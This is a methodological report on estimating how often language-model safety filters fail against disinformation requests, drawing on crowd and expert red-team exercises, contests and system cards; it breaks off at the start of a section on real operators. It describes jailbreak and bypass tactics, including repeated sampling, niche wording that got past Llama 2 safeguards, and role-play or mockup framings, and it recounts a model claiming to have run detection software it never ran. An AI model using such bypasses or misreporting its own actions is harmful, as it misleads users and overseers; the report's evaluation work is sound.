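# Estimating Real-World Failure Rates of Language Model Safety Filters from Red-Team Data

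## What failure rate is being estimated

The failure rate of a language model's safety filter is the share of requests, within a stated population of requests, to which the deployed model gives an answer that the filter is meant to stop. Developers and outside auditors want to know this rate before a model is released to the public. Most of their evidence is red-team data, the records of people trying to make a model misbehave. Crowdworkers and volunteers write many of these attempts cheaply, while specialists write or judge far fewer at a much higher cost. The statistical problem is to combine both kinds of record into an estimate of how often real disinformation operators get what they want from a deployed model. Researchers have tested many parts of a solution separately, but nobody appears to have published a complete one.

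### The filter, the red team and the judge

"Safety filter" is shorthand for every part of a deployed system that is meant to stop harmful answers. Developers train the model to refuse some requests. They also write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every conversation, and run classifiers, which are programs that scan incoming requests and outgoing answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its safeguards as work on several layers: policy, model training, testing for harmful outputs, real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse.

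The measured failure rate depends heavily on which safety layers are running during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the model gave a harmless answer to harmful single-message requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 96.34% through the API with no system prompt, and 98.54% on claude.ai, the consumer site, with a near-final version of the production system prompt. The corresponding failure rates are 3.66% and 1.46%, so the first is 2.5 times the second. The system prompt may not account for all of the gap, since the claude.ai test ran only with the model's "thinking" mode on, while the API figure combines results with it on and off. Neither test included the real-time probes and offline monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so neither gives the failure rate of the full production system.

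Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent. If a campaign invents a polling date to keep people at home, it is spreading disinformation, and a man who believes the date and forwards it to his family is spreading misinformation. This distinction is hard to apply when labeling model outputs, because the intent is usually that of the person asking, and the text shows little of it. The same fake notice could be used in a media-literacy class or by a network of fake accounts.

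The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators that searches for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition of red teaming as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration, but adds that the field lacks consensus on scope, structure and assessment criteria. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) divide red teaming into three categories. Expert red teamers are skilled in adversarial misuse or in the subject matter. Public red teamers need no such skill and may find failures that experts would not think to look for. In the third category, software generates attacks automatically.

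A crowd prompt is one written by a paid crowdworker, a volunteer or a contest entrant, and an expert prompt is one written by a specialist in disinformation or adversarial testing. An expert label is a specialist's verdict on whether an output is harmful disinformation, whoever wrote the prompt. Expert labels are expensive, so most red-team records are labelled by a judge instead. A judge is a cheaper labeller that may be a person or another language model, and it makes mistakes.

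### Estimates and estimands

The usual summary of a red-team exercise is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or goals that the judge counts as successful. It describes the prompts that the testers sent. An auditor wants to draw a conclusion about prompts that nobody has sent yet, which requires using the ASR to estimate an exact quantity that statisticians call the estimand.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the difference with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the people in the trial, but a doctor choosing between the treatments needs the survival rates in the wider population of patients. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard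 one, the comparison would have been invalid at any sample size. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of ASRs often contain a mismatch of this kind, and that readers miss it because all the numbers are called ASRs.

Their remedy is to write the estimand as a probabilistic threat model with three components, M = (s, D, C). The success criterion s equals 1 if an answer counts as undesirable for a given request and 0 otherwise. D is a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, each represented by a plain harmful prompt before any jailbreak is applied. C describes the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. The failure rate is then the probability that a goal drawn from D, pursued under C, leads to an answer for which s equals 1.

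Choosing which failure rate to estimate involves many decisions. In an invented example, operators want to keep voters in certain districts at home during a regional election.

A provider's rules give a starting point for the criterion s. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company forbids using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, or spread misleading information about voting processes. These rules don't settle whether a labeller should count a fake notice about polling hours if its last line admits that it is fictional, or general advice on discouraging voters. One workable rule would set s to 1 when the answer contains a false statement about when, where or how to vote, presents it as fact, and needs no more than light editing before someone posts it. This choice affects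 every later figure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected incidents, query volume times failure probability, under several definitions of failure for the same 9,000 answers per model. The ratios between models changed with the definition, because the broader definitions also counted some non-refusals and gibberish.

The goal distribution D might be 50% false polling dates and hours, 30% invented eligibility rules and 20% rumours of violence at polling stations, in whatever mix of languages the operators use. These proportions are made up, and real ones would have to come from evidence about real operators, not from a list of prompts that testers found interesting to write.

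Under C, the operators might hold ordinary accounts on the consumer site, with every layer of the filter running. They cannot see or alter the model's weights, but they may rephrase and retry up to ten times per goal. If they used the API with no system prompt instead, the estimand would change, as it did between Anthropic's two test settings.

In an actual test, a judge stands in for s and a finite set of prompts stands in for D. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two requirements for comparing ASRs. *Conceptual coherence* means that the estimands are worth comparing, and *measurement validity* means that each ASR measures its estimand. A comparison can meet one requirement and fail the other. Their deliberately silly example defines undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise and easy to measure without error but useless as an account of safety.

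Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a real example that is close to disinformation. Chu and colleagues had written 160 "harmful" prompts based on the usage policies of large providers, ten for each of 16 categories, and reported attack success above 0.80 for "Political Activities" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against OpenAI's policy at the time. They found that complying would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly not a violation for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could help with a campaign, and it could truthfully answer yes without producing any campaign material. Llama 3 responded to a prompt for help with a large number of campaign posts with a request for more information. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about disinformation, even if the judge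 scored them carefully.

The same paper warns against reading a higher attack success rate (ASR) for one category of harm as greater vulnerability to that harm, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts across categories. It allows the comparison when each set of prompts follows the distribution of harmful requests that users actually send. Estimating a failure rate for real disinformation operators likewise requires prompts that follow the distribution of requests those operators send.

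### Four denominators

A written threat model still doesn't specify the denominator of the failure rate. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests in a month. Twenty operators send 2,000 of them, seeking 200 particular pieces of disinformation, each of which counts as one goal. The model produces harmful disinformation 120 times, always for these operators. Those 120 failures satisfy 50 of the goals, and 12 of the operators obtain at least one usable piece.

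| Denominator | Count (invented) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in all traffic | 120 of 1,000,000 | 0.012% |
| Malicious requests | 120 of 2,000 | 6% |
| Goals | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Operators | 12 of 20 | 60% |

The largest rate is 5,000 times the smallest, yet all of them correctly describe the same month. They suit different decisions. A provider estimating how many harmful outputs its moderators will face can multiply the rate in all traffic by the expected volume. An engineer comparing two versions of a filter would use the rate among malicious requests, because the rate in all traffic also falls when harmless requests increase. An election authority wants to know whether people who want this material can get it, which the rates per goal and per operator measure more closely.

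A change to the filter can also affect the rates differently. Suppose the developer tightens it and the operators respond by trying twice as often. They now send 4,000 requests, still obtain 120 pieces of disinformation, and still satisfy 50 goals. The failure rate per malicious request has halved to 3%, so a developer who reports only that rate would announce an improvement, even though the public is exposed to as much disinformation as before.

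Moving from malicious requests to all traffic takes one multiplication. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on binary pass/fail proportions as their main or only measure. They propose this adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

If every answer that is not a failure counts as a refusal, the invented numbers above give 0.06 × 0.002 = 0.00012, or 0.012%. In one of their own examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of benchmark requests about self-harm, and such requests made up about 5 in 10,000 requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying the 2.2% it did not refuse by that share gives about 11 per million requests.

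The formula assumes that every answer other than a refusal is a failure, although a model can comply with a request and produce something harmless. It also assumes that the refusal rate on benchmark prompts holds for real requests, which may be easier or harder to refuse. An auditor cannot calculate the rate per goal or per operator with this kind of multiplication, because those rates depend on which requests belonged to the same attempt and which came from the same person.

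In its election tests, Anthropic gave its models 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate ones. It reported appropriate responses in 100% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which corresponds to one inappropriate response from Sonnet. The combined score doesn't show whether Sonnet complied with a harmful request, which would make its failure rate on harmful requests 1 in 300, or refused a legitimate one, which would make that rate zero.

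Anthropic also simulated multi-turn conversations that followed the steps of an influence operation, which it defines as a coordinated effort to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. In the later Opus 5 system card, Anthropic counts a multi-turn conversation as appropriate only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. If the election tests used the same rule, Sonnet responded inappropriately at least once in 10% of conversations. The scripted tactics were also harder than single questions, so scoring whole conversations probably explains only part of the gap between 90% and Sonnet's 99.8% on single questions. Someone could accurately quote either figure as Anthropic's result for Sonnet on elections.

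### One try or many

The rate per goal exceeds the rate per request in the invented month because the operators could try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison of two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested their own method, Generation Exploitation, against GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. For Generation Exploitation they drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling configurations, or 392 answers per prompt, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one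 for the judge. For GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt, they drew only one answer per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two reported rates therefore estimate different quantities, and comparing them cannot show which method is better.

To see how much of the effect came from repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 plain prompts. On the 13B model, the one-shot success rate, measured on a single sampled answer, stayed near 0.2 under almost every configuration and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word). But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature.

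The explanation is that the higher temperature spread the chance of success across more prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. The average hardly moved, but a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries. In an extreme hypothetical case, if two prompts in ten always succeed and eight never do, the success rate is 0.2 for one try and 0.2 for fifty. If all ten succeed with probability 0.2 on each try, the one-shot rate is still 0.2, but after fifty tries nearly every prompt has succeeded. The average one-shot rate is therefore not enough to predict how often persistent attackers will succeed.

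In a separate test they sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0, and 0.83 of them succeeded at least once in 50 tries. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.31 for a single try with that model and those prompts, and 0.88 for the best of the 17 jailbreak methods they studied. The judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but asking the plain question 50 times seems to come close to the strongest jailbreak in the study. The difference between 0.83 and the earlier 0.2 can't be attributed to repetition alone, because model size, prompts and temperature also changed. Some of the 160 prompts were the barely harmful ones described above. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are useful for showing how repeated tries raise the chance of success, but current filters may do much better or worse.

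The label "Top-1" does not distinguish these estimands. Some papers use it for success on at least one of many tries at a goal, but the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, an automatic generator of jailbreak prompts, uses it for the success rate of the single best template across all goals.

The appropriate version of the failure rate for disinformation depends on how the operator works. If the operator reads each draft and regenerates until one is usable, the at-least-one-in-K rate applies, and K depends on the operator's patience and how soon the provider closes the account. If an automated pipeline posts whatever the model returns, the one-shot rate applies. The auditor should state in the conditions C which case they assume and what K is.

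### Searching for failures without counting them

Much red teaming does not try to estimate a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a type of "existence proof" that finds examples of undesirable behaviour, including kinds nobody had anticipated, without trying to quantify them. The Opus 5 system card includes a cybersecurity example in which Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the model's safeguards and completed one of the set tasks, using prompting specific to that task. This shows that a skilled team could bypass the safeguards on that task. It does not give a probability of failure, because the hours spent don't tell us the number of attempts, and the attempts were not a sample of what real attackers do.

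More hours of red-teaming would not fix this, because good red-teamers pursue what works and drop what doesn't. Once they find a phrasing that defeats the filter, they can use it to produce ten failures or a thousand, so the apparent failure rate depends on how often they choose to repeat it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all significantly influence the outcome. Red-team results also go out of date. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cautions that risks found at one point in time may no longer be present in an updated system. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to fixed sets of prompts that developers select because they are likely to elicit failures, and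 takes its rates from real traffic instead.

Finding no failures also proves little. The red team may have missed the prompts that can produce harmful output, or tried them and happened to get a harmless answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports many cases in which a "safe" model's harmful outputs are rare but would still occur at deployment scale.

Yet an auditor who skipped red-teaming would have a worse estimate. A single confirmed failure refutes any claim that the filter cannot fail in that way. More importantly, a failure rate covers only the kinds of request that somebody thought to put into D. Kinds that nobody thought of get a weight of zero by default, and red-teamers are good at finding them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) identifies the primary objective of existing practice as coverage, a comprehensive view of a system's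 "harm surface". When Anthropic's policy experts read the Opus 5 transcripts, they found that in several domains the failures clustered in requests presented as mockups, fiction or role-play. An auditor studying fake polling notices would now be careless to leave out requests for a "mockup" of one, even though that observation is not a rate.

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish red teaming, which identifies failures, from field testing, which determines their extent in regular use. In field testing, ordinary people use a system over several sessions under semi-controlled conditions. Few of them will be disinformation operators, so estimates for this harm must also rely partly on red-team records. Whether those records can support an estimate depends largely on decisions the organisers make beforehand. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions to settle in advance, including which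 threat model the exercise probes and what criteria will be used to assess its success. To estimate a rate, the organisers also need to log every attempt, including those the model refused, along with its goal and the person who made it.

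## How crowd exercises and expert audits produce their data

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events to describe four steps that most red-team exercises on generative AI follow. Organisers gather a group of people, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results. Each step affects which prompts end up in the record, so an auditor estimating a failure rate from that record has to know how the organisers handled all four.

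### A paid crowd

Anthropic ran and closely documented an early exercise of this kind. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe how 324 people made 38,961 attacks on the company's models, where an attack is one conversation in which someone tries to get a harmful answer. The models are long obsolete, so an auditor can learn little about present filters from the attack success rates, but the prompts are still used. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, list the collection among four widely used red-team datasets. They also found in interviews with 22 practitioners that some repurpose existing collections instead of writing new prompts.

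Anthropic recruited 307 US-based workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. About two thirds of those who answered a demographic survey had a college degree, twice the share in the US population.

Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. At that rate, the whole collection would have cost $58,000 to $74,000, excluding the wages of the staff who ran it. The true figure differs somewhat because Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Paying by the set rewards speed, and some workers repeatedly used the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing only the values of X and Y.

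Anthropic told workers to "make the AI behave badly" but did not define "harmful". Workers saw a short list of example topics, chose any subject they were comfortable with, and described their plan in a few words before starting. When reviewers later tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, the five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Ganguli and colleagues mapped the whole collection and found only a small cluster of attempts to elicit misinformation. A success rate over all 38,961 attacks therefore mostly reflects harms other than misinformation.

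At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, so each turn had two chances to produce a failure. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being harmful (a hypothetical figure), at least one answer in a pair would be harmful 19% of the time. An operator who gets one answer per request would see a rate of 10%.

Anthropic asked for four turns but did not enforce a limit, and most conversations ran for one to four turns. A worker could stop at the first bad answer or give up after the first refusal, so the number of tries before each success depended on the worker's patience. After five conversations, workers could do another set.

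At the end of each conversation the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The ratings bunched at the two extremes, and on this measure about 35% of attacks succeeded. That figure combines results from twelve models that differed in size and safety measures. One model received 46% of the attacks, because Anthropic needed those conversations as training data. Reviewers who reread a sample often disagreed with the workers, and with one another, about which attacks had succeeded.

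Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their dataset. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Anthropic did not know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from a useless one. Disinformation poses the same difficulty, since a worker who doesn't know a state's registration deadline can't tell whether the model has given a false one. No crowd worker attacked the models' ability to write code, although the models were trained partly on code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff also succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the dataset.

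### Public contests

Public contests offer prizes instead of wages. At the 2023 meeting of DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes to attack a randomly assigned model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The models came from eight developers. Participants could attempt 21 challenges, including making the model produce false information about a political event or politician. Other challenges involved faulty arithmetic, invented landmarks and discriminatory statements. Seven judges scored the submissions, and winners were offered a graphics card, as *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports.

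The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. They put the acceptance rate at 45.39%, although those counts give 42.3%. They give an average of 3.82 conversations per user, but the totals imply 7.8, so the averages may use different definitions from the totals. ITPro Today later described the 2,702 as all the submissions, which would leave out the rejected ones.

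Even the corrected 42.3% is a poor estimate of a failure rate. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had worked, so the figure measures how often the judges agreed with them. Dividing the accepted submissions by all conversations gives 15.5%, which includes the abandoned attempts but still combines the political and arithmetic challenges and pools all the models. An auditor interested in disinformation would need every conversation from the political challenge, submitted or not, separated by model. Separating the challenges matters because, according to ITPro Today's summary of the organisers' report, the chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies.

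The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a smaller exercise on disinformation alone. *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes how 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science attacked Llama 2 in October 2023. Each student played two of four roles: a well-meaning "Good Samaritan", a profiteer, an attention hacker and a coordinated influence operator. In two hours they made over 260 submissions, most of which contained apparent misinformation. Participants were instructed to submit a conversation once the model had produced the desired falsehood, so a high success rate among submissions was to be expected, however good the filter was.

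*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes another DEF CON contest, held in 2024, which targeted the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo together with a separate filter called WildGuard. The 495 participants wrote 200 "flaw reports", each arguing that the system did not behave as its documentation claimed, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The judging panel at first rejected single harmful answers as evidence of a flaw, then introduced $50 bounties for interesting ones, alongside $500 bounties for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for single jailbreak prompts at the end of the first day. A count of accepted reports would therefore combine reports judged by two different standards.

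The 2024 contest kept one record that an estimate needs, a log of every prompt and answer, so participants could not exaggerate a weakness by showing only the attempts that had worked. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the filter was running in a more permissive configuration than they had expected, which made jailbreaks easier. An auditor therefore could not assume that failures would be as frequent in a stricter configuration.

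| Exercise | People | Attempts on record | Successes | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 conversations | about 35% | the attackers |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions | 2,702 accepted | contest judges |
| Royal Society, 2023 | 40 | over 260 submissions | most | organisers' staff |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | 200 reports | $7,400 in bounties | developer's panel |

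### What the instructions change

Anthropic's open-ended brief was one option among many. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions differ, including length, the use of examples and whether the text defines the harm. They then tested experimentally how much some of these differences matter.

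The study started from five instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers, including Anthropic's from 2022. A language model rewrote each instruction for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts under each of the 45 resulting instructions, and an automatic procedure refined them against five target models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 were usable. Attack success here means the share of attacks for which another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the target model's answer at least 6 out of 10 for harmful compliance.

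Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time under the vaguest instructions, 16.1% at the middle level of detail and 17.3% at the most detailed. The success rate was 18.0% with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. It was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Instructions that defined the harm had a success rate of 15.1%, compared with 18.7% for those that did not. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. A low failure count may therefore reflect the instructions almost as much as the filter.

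More detailed instructions had opposite effects on different types of harm, which the averages obscure. On GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under the vaguest instructions and about 5% under the more detailed ones, because naming a severe harm triggered refusals. Across all five targets, attacks aimed at psychological harm succeeded most often, 22.7% of the time, under the most detailed instructions.

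It is uncertain how far this carries over to a human crowd. The attackers were language models, which are known to be sensitive to wording, and disinformation was not among the harms tested. Feffer and colleagues deliberately assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the length, examples and definitions were whatever the original texts contained. There were only five original texts, so comparing instructions with and without examples means comparing a few organisations' documents, which also differ in other ways. The main patterns still appeared when a frontier model was the attacker and when one was the target. An auditor comparing two filters should at least give both groups of testers the same instructions, and publish them.

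Organisers can also partly control which subjects testers cover. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), program-generated instructions specified which rule each of 227 red-teamers should break, how adversarial to be and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group to target. The red-teamers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before starting. They produced 8,360 dialogues with a Google model in January 2024.

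Weidinger and colleagues then sorted samples of similar size from four collections into 20 themes. The largest theme in Anthropic's 2022 data was requests for help with malicious acts (21% of conversations). In the DEF CON 2023 data it was refusals and questions about AI training (18%), and in STAR it was gender and racial bias (25%), as the instructions intended. The theme covering US politics made up 1.8% of Anthropic's sample, 5.0% of DEF CON's and 6.3% of STAR's. Participants in the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises chose their own topics and also concentrated on some themes, though their organisers had not picked those themes.

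The fourth collection contained real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. Its largest theme, advice and recommendations, made up 30% of the sample but at most 1.3% of any red-team collection. Probably few of those users were disinformation operators, whose requests may differ from those in both the flagged conversations and the red-team data.

### What specialists do differently

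Specialists can improve an exercise by choosing which false claims to test before anyone writes a prompt. The Royal Society asked health and climate scientists to suggest scenarios, and they recommended subjects that have data but lack public understanding or scientific agreement. One scientist proposed testing whether the model would pick out only the neutral or favourable findings on glyphosate weedkillers. A crowdworker is more likely to try a well-known falsehood, which the filter's developers have probably also thought of.

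The results support this concern. Llama 2's safeguards generally held against well-known false claims about COVID-19 and climate change, but one participant reported that niche terms, such as "radiative forcing" in place of "climate change", got around a fair number of them. A crowd that tests only well-known claims will therefore probably underestimate the failure rate for obscure ones. However, the exercise had no comparison group of non-scientists, so its results don't measure how much the students' training added.

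Knowledge also matters in judging the answers. In STAR, professional fact-checkers labelled the dialogues about public discourse, and medical professionals labelled those about medicine. For attacks on demographic groups, Weidinger and colleagues tried to use labellers from the targeted group. These labellers judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For labellers from outside the group, the paper's text gives 30% and a table gives 39%. Neither figure fits well with the 41% that the table reports for them on each of the two rules separately. The gap between the two sets of labellers could be 15 percentage points or 6. When the results were split by rule, the gap was statistically significant only for hate speech.

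Weidinger and colleagues also had members of the targeted group write half of the attacks, and found no significant difference in success between these and the other attacks. This suggests that lived experience helps people recognise a harmful answer more than it helps them provoke one. The result may not hold for election disinformation, where a tester has to know which false voting rules local voters would believe. Some people do bring local knowledge to public contests. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant at DEF CON in 2023 who tested how students in his home state of Oklahoma might use chatbots in disputes over the teaching of history.

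Persistence depends less on expertise than it seems to. STAR dialogues averaged 16.4 turns, compared with one to four for most of Anthropic's, but the STAR attackers were not chosen as specialists in attacking models. Their instructions encouraged 10 to 15 turns and they were paid for their time, so organisers can evidently buy some persistence from a crowd. One participant in the 2024 DEF CON contest, a security engineer, kept revising after the panel rejected his single prompts and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total payout.

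Sustained attacks by specialists cost more than crowd work. The roughly 100 hours that Trajectory Labs spent attacking Claude Opus 5 would cost $15,000 at a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour. In the same time, a Mechanical Turk worker in Anthropic's exercise could have held at least 1,000 conversations for $1,500 to $1,900. Expert judging also takes time. McGregor and colleagues compare assessing each of their 200 reports to a small peer review, and sent most back at the first stage to save effort.

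Experts also miss failures. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, gives an example in *GenAI, Disinformation & The Critical Importance*. Its staff tested a leading model that could analyse images and found that it labelled real pictures of some politicians as deepfakes and deepfakes of others as authentic. The model's output also described running detection software that it had never run. The developer replied that academics and specialists in elections and disinformation had tested this scenario and concluded that it could not happen. According to GDELT, none of them had tried different politicians and topics, and its own staff found the fault in under a minute using basic tests.

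This is a single anecdote about an unnamed company, from an organisation that argues developers should consult users like itself. It also concerns a model that judges images, whereas the failure rate here is for writing disinformation. But the mistake it describes is easy to make. Specialists with the same training may test the same few phrasings and treat them as representative of the whole subject.

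People who know a subject do not necessarily know how to manipulate a model. The Royal Society did not screen its students for prompting skill or train them in it, and it recommends that future exercises teach participants to hide malicious intent in harmless-looking requests. All participants were in Greater London, so the exercise offers little evidence about other languages and countries.

### Prompts that break no rule

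Some prompts in red-team collections ask for nothing clearly harmful, such as nine of the ten political prompts in Chu and colleagues' set of 160. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in the "Adult Content" category, where prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult website subscriptions work. In that category and some others, the reported success rates for plain prompts on a single try reached 80% to 94%. Many of the responses counted as successes may be proper answers to harmless questions.

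Such prompts can swamp the real signal. In an invented set of 100 prompts, 40 would yield disinformation if answered and 60 would not. The model complies with 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, and the judge counts every compliant answer as a success. The attack success rate is then

(40 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.90) / 100 = 58%

although the failure rate on the prompts that matter is 10%. If the developer improves the filter so that it stops half of the real failures, the attack success rate falls only to 56%. If the developer instead makes the model refuse half of the harmless requests it used to answer, the rate falls to 31%. The second change looks far more impressive and does nothing against disinformation.

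A specialist can prevent much of this by reading the prompts before the test and checking whether the answer each one seeks would meet the success criterion. Judging the prompts by tone would not work. One student in the Royal Society exercise asked why hydrogen is better than natural gas for heating, and received claims that the student considered misleading or even untrue. Another typed "Tell me about long COVID", and Llama 2 replied that no such condition exists. Both answers are misinformation, but whether they count towards a disinformation failure rate depends on whether the criterion includes errors made in reply to an honest question.

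### Counting people as well as prompts

A large collection may contain less information than its size suggests, because one person's prompts resemble each other. People reuse phrasing that worked and return to subjects they know. They also differ in skill, and Ganguli and colleagues found that certain workers were especially effective.

Survey statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation (ICC). For red-team data it is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts by the same person. It is 0 if they are no more alike than prompts by different people, and 1 if everything a person tries either succeeds or fails together. When each person writes m prompts, the correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated success rate by the *design effect*:

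design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The formula follows from adding the variances and covariances of the outcomes. If each outcome has variance σ², the average of m independent outcomes has variance σ²/m. When the outcomes come from the same person, each also has a covariance of ICC × σ² with each of the other m − 1, which raises the variance of the average to (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

Suppose that 250 people write 20 prompts each and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 5,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,040 independent ones. If 10% of the prompts succeed, the 95% margin of error is 1.8 percentage points. Treating the prompts as independent would give 0.8.

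Asking the same people for more prompts hardly helps. If the 250 people write 200 prompts each, the collection grows to 50,000, but its effective size rises only to about 1,225. It can't exceed 250 / 0.2 = 1,250, however many prompts they write. Five thousand people writing one prompt each would provide 5,000 independent prompts.

Real crowds contribute unevenly, which makes the loss worse. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or some 620 each, compared with about 28 each for the rest. When contributions vary, m in the formula becomes an average weighted towards the most prolific workers. Here it is about 500 if workers within each group contributed equally, and higher if they didn't. With m at about 500 and the same invented ICC of 0.2, the 38,961 attacks would be equivalent to only about 380 independent ones, or about 1,490 with an ICC of 0.05.

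Ganguli and colleagues checked that prolific and unusually effective workers had not significantly influenced their main results, which compare models. They had assigned workers to models at random, so much of the difference between workers should cancel out in these comparisons. That difference can still bias the result when an auditor uses the same data to estimate how often one model fails. If all workers received the same instructions, adding more workers does not average out the effect of those instructions.

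Expert prompts are also clustered by author, and they usually come from far fewer people. If five specialists write 40 prompts each and the ICC is again 0.2, their 200 prompts give about as much information as 23 independent ones. If each specialist wrote ten more, the effective sample size would still be about 23, while adding a sixth specialist who wrote 40 would raise it to 27.

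## How real disinformation operators differ from crowd red-teamers

Data from a large crowd of independent red-teamers can still give the wrong failure rate if real operators ask for different things. The best public evidence of what they ask for is in the case studies, called threat reports, that AI companies publish about accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four more, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another two. The operators in these fifteen cases include Russian state-media staff, a French advertising agency, Iranian propaganda officials and one man in a rural district of Bangladesh.

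### What operators ask for

The operators mostly used the models for ordinary writing. In fourteen of the fifteen cases, the operator used the model to produce text for an audience. The exception was a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who mainly wanted help polishing internal status reports.

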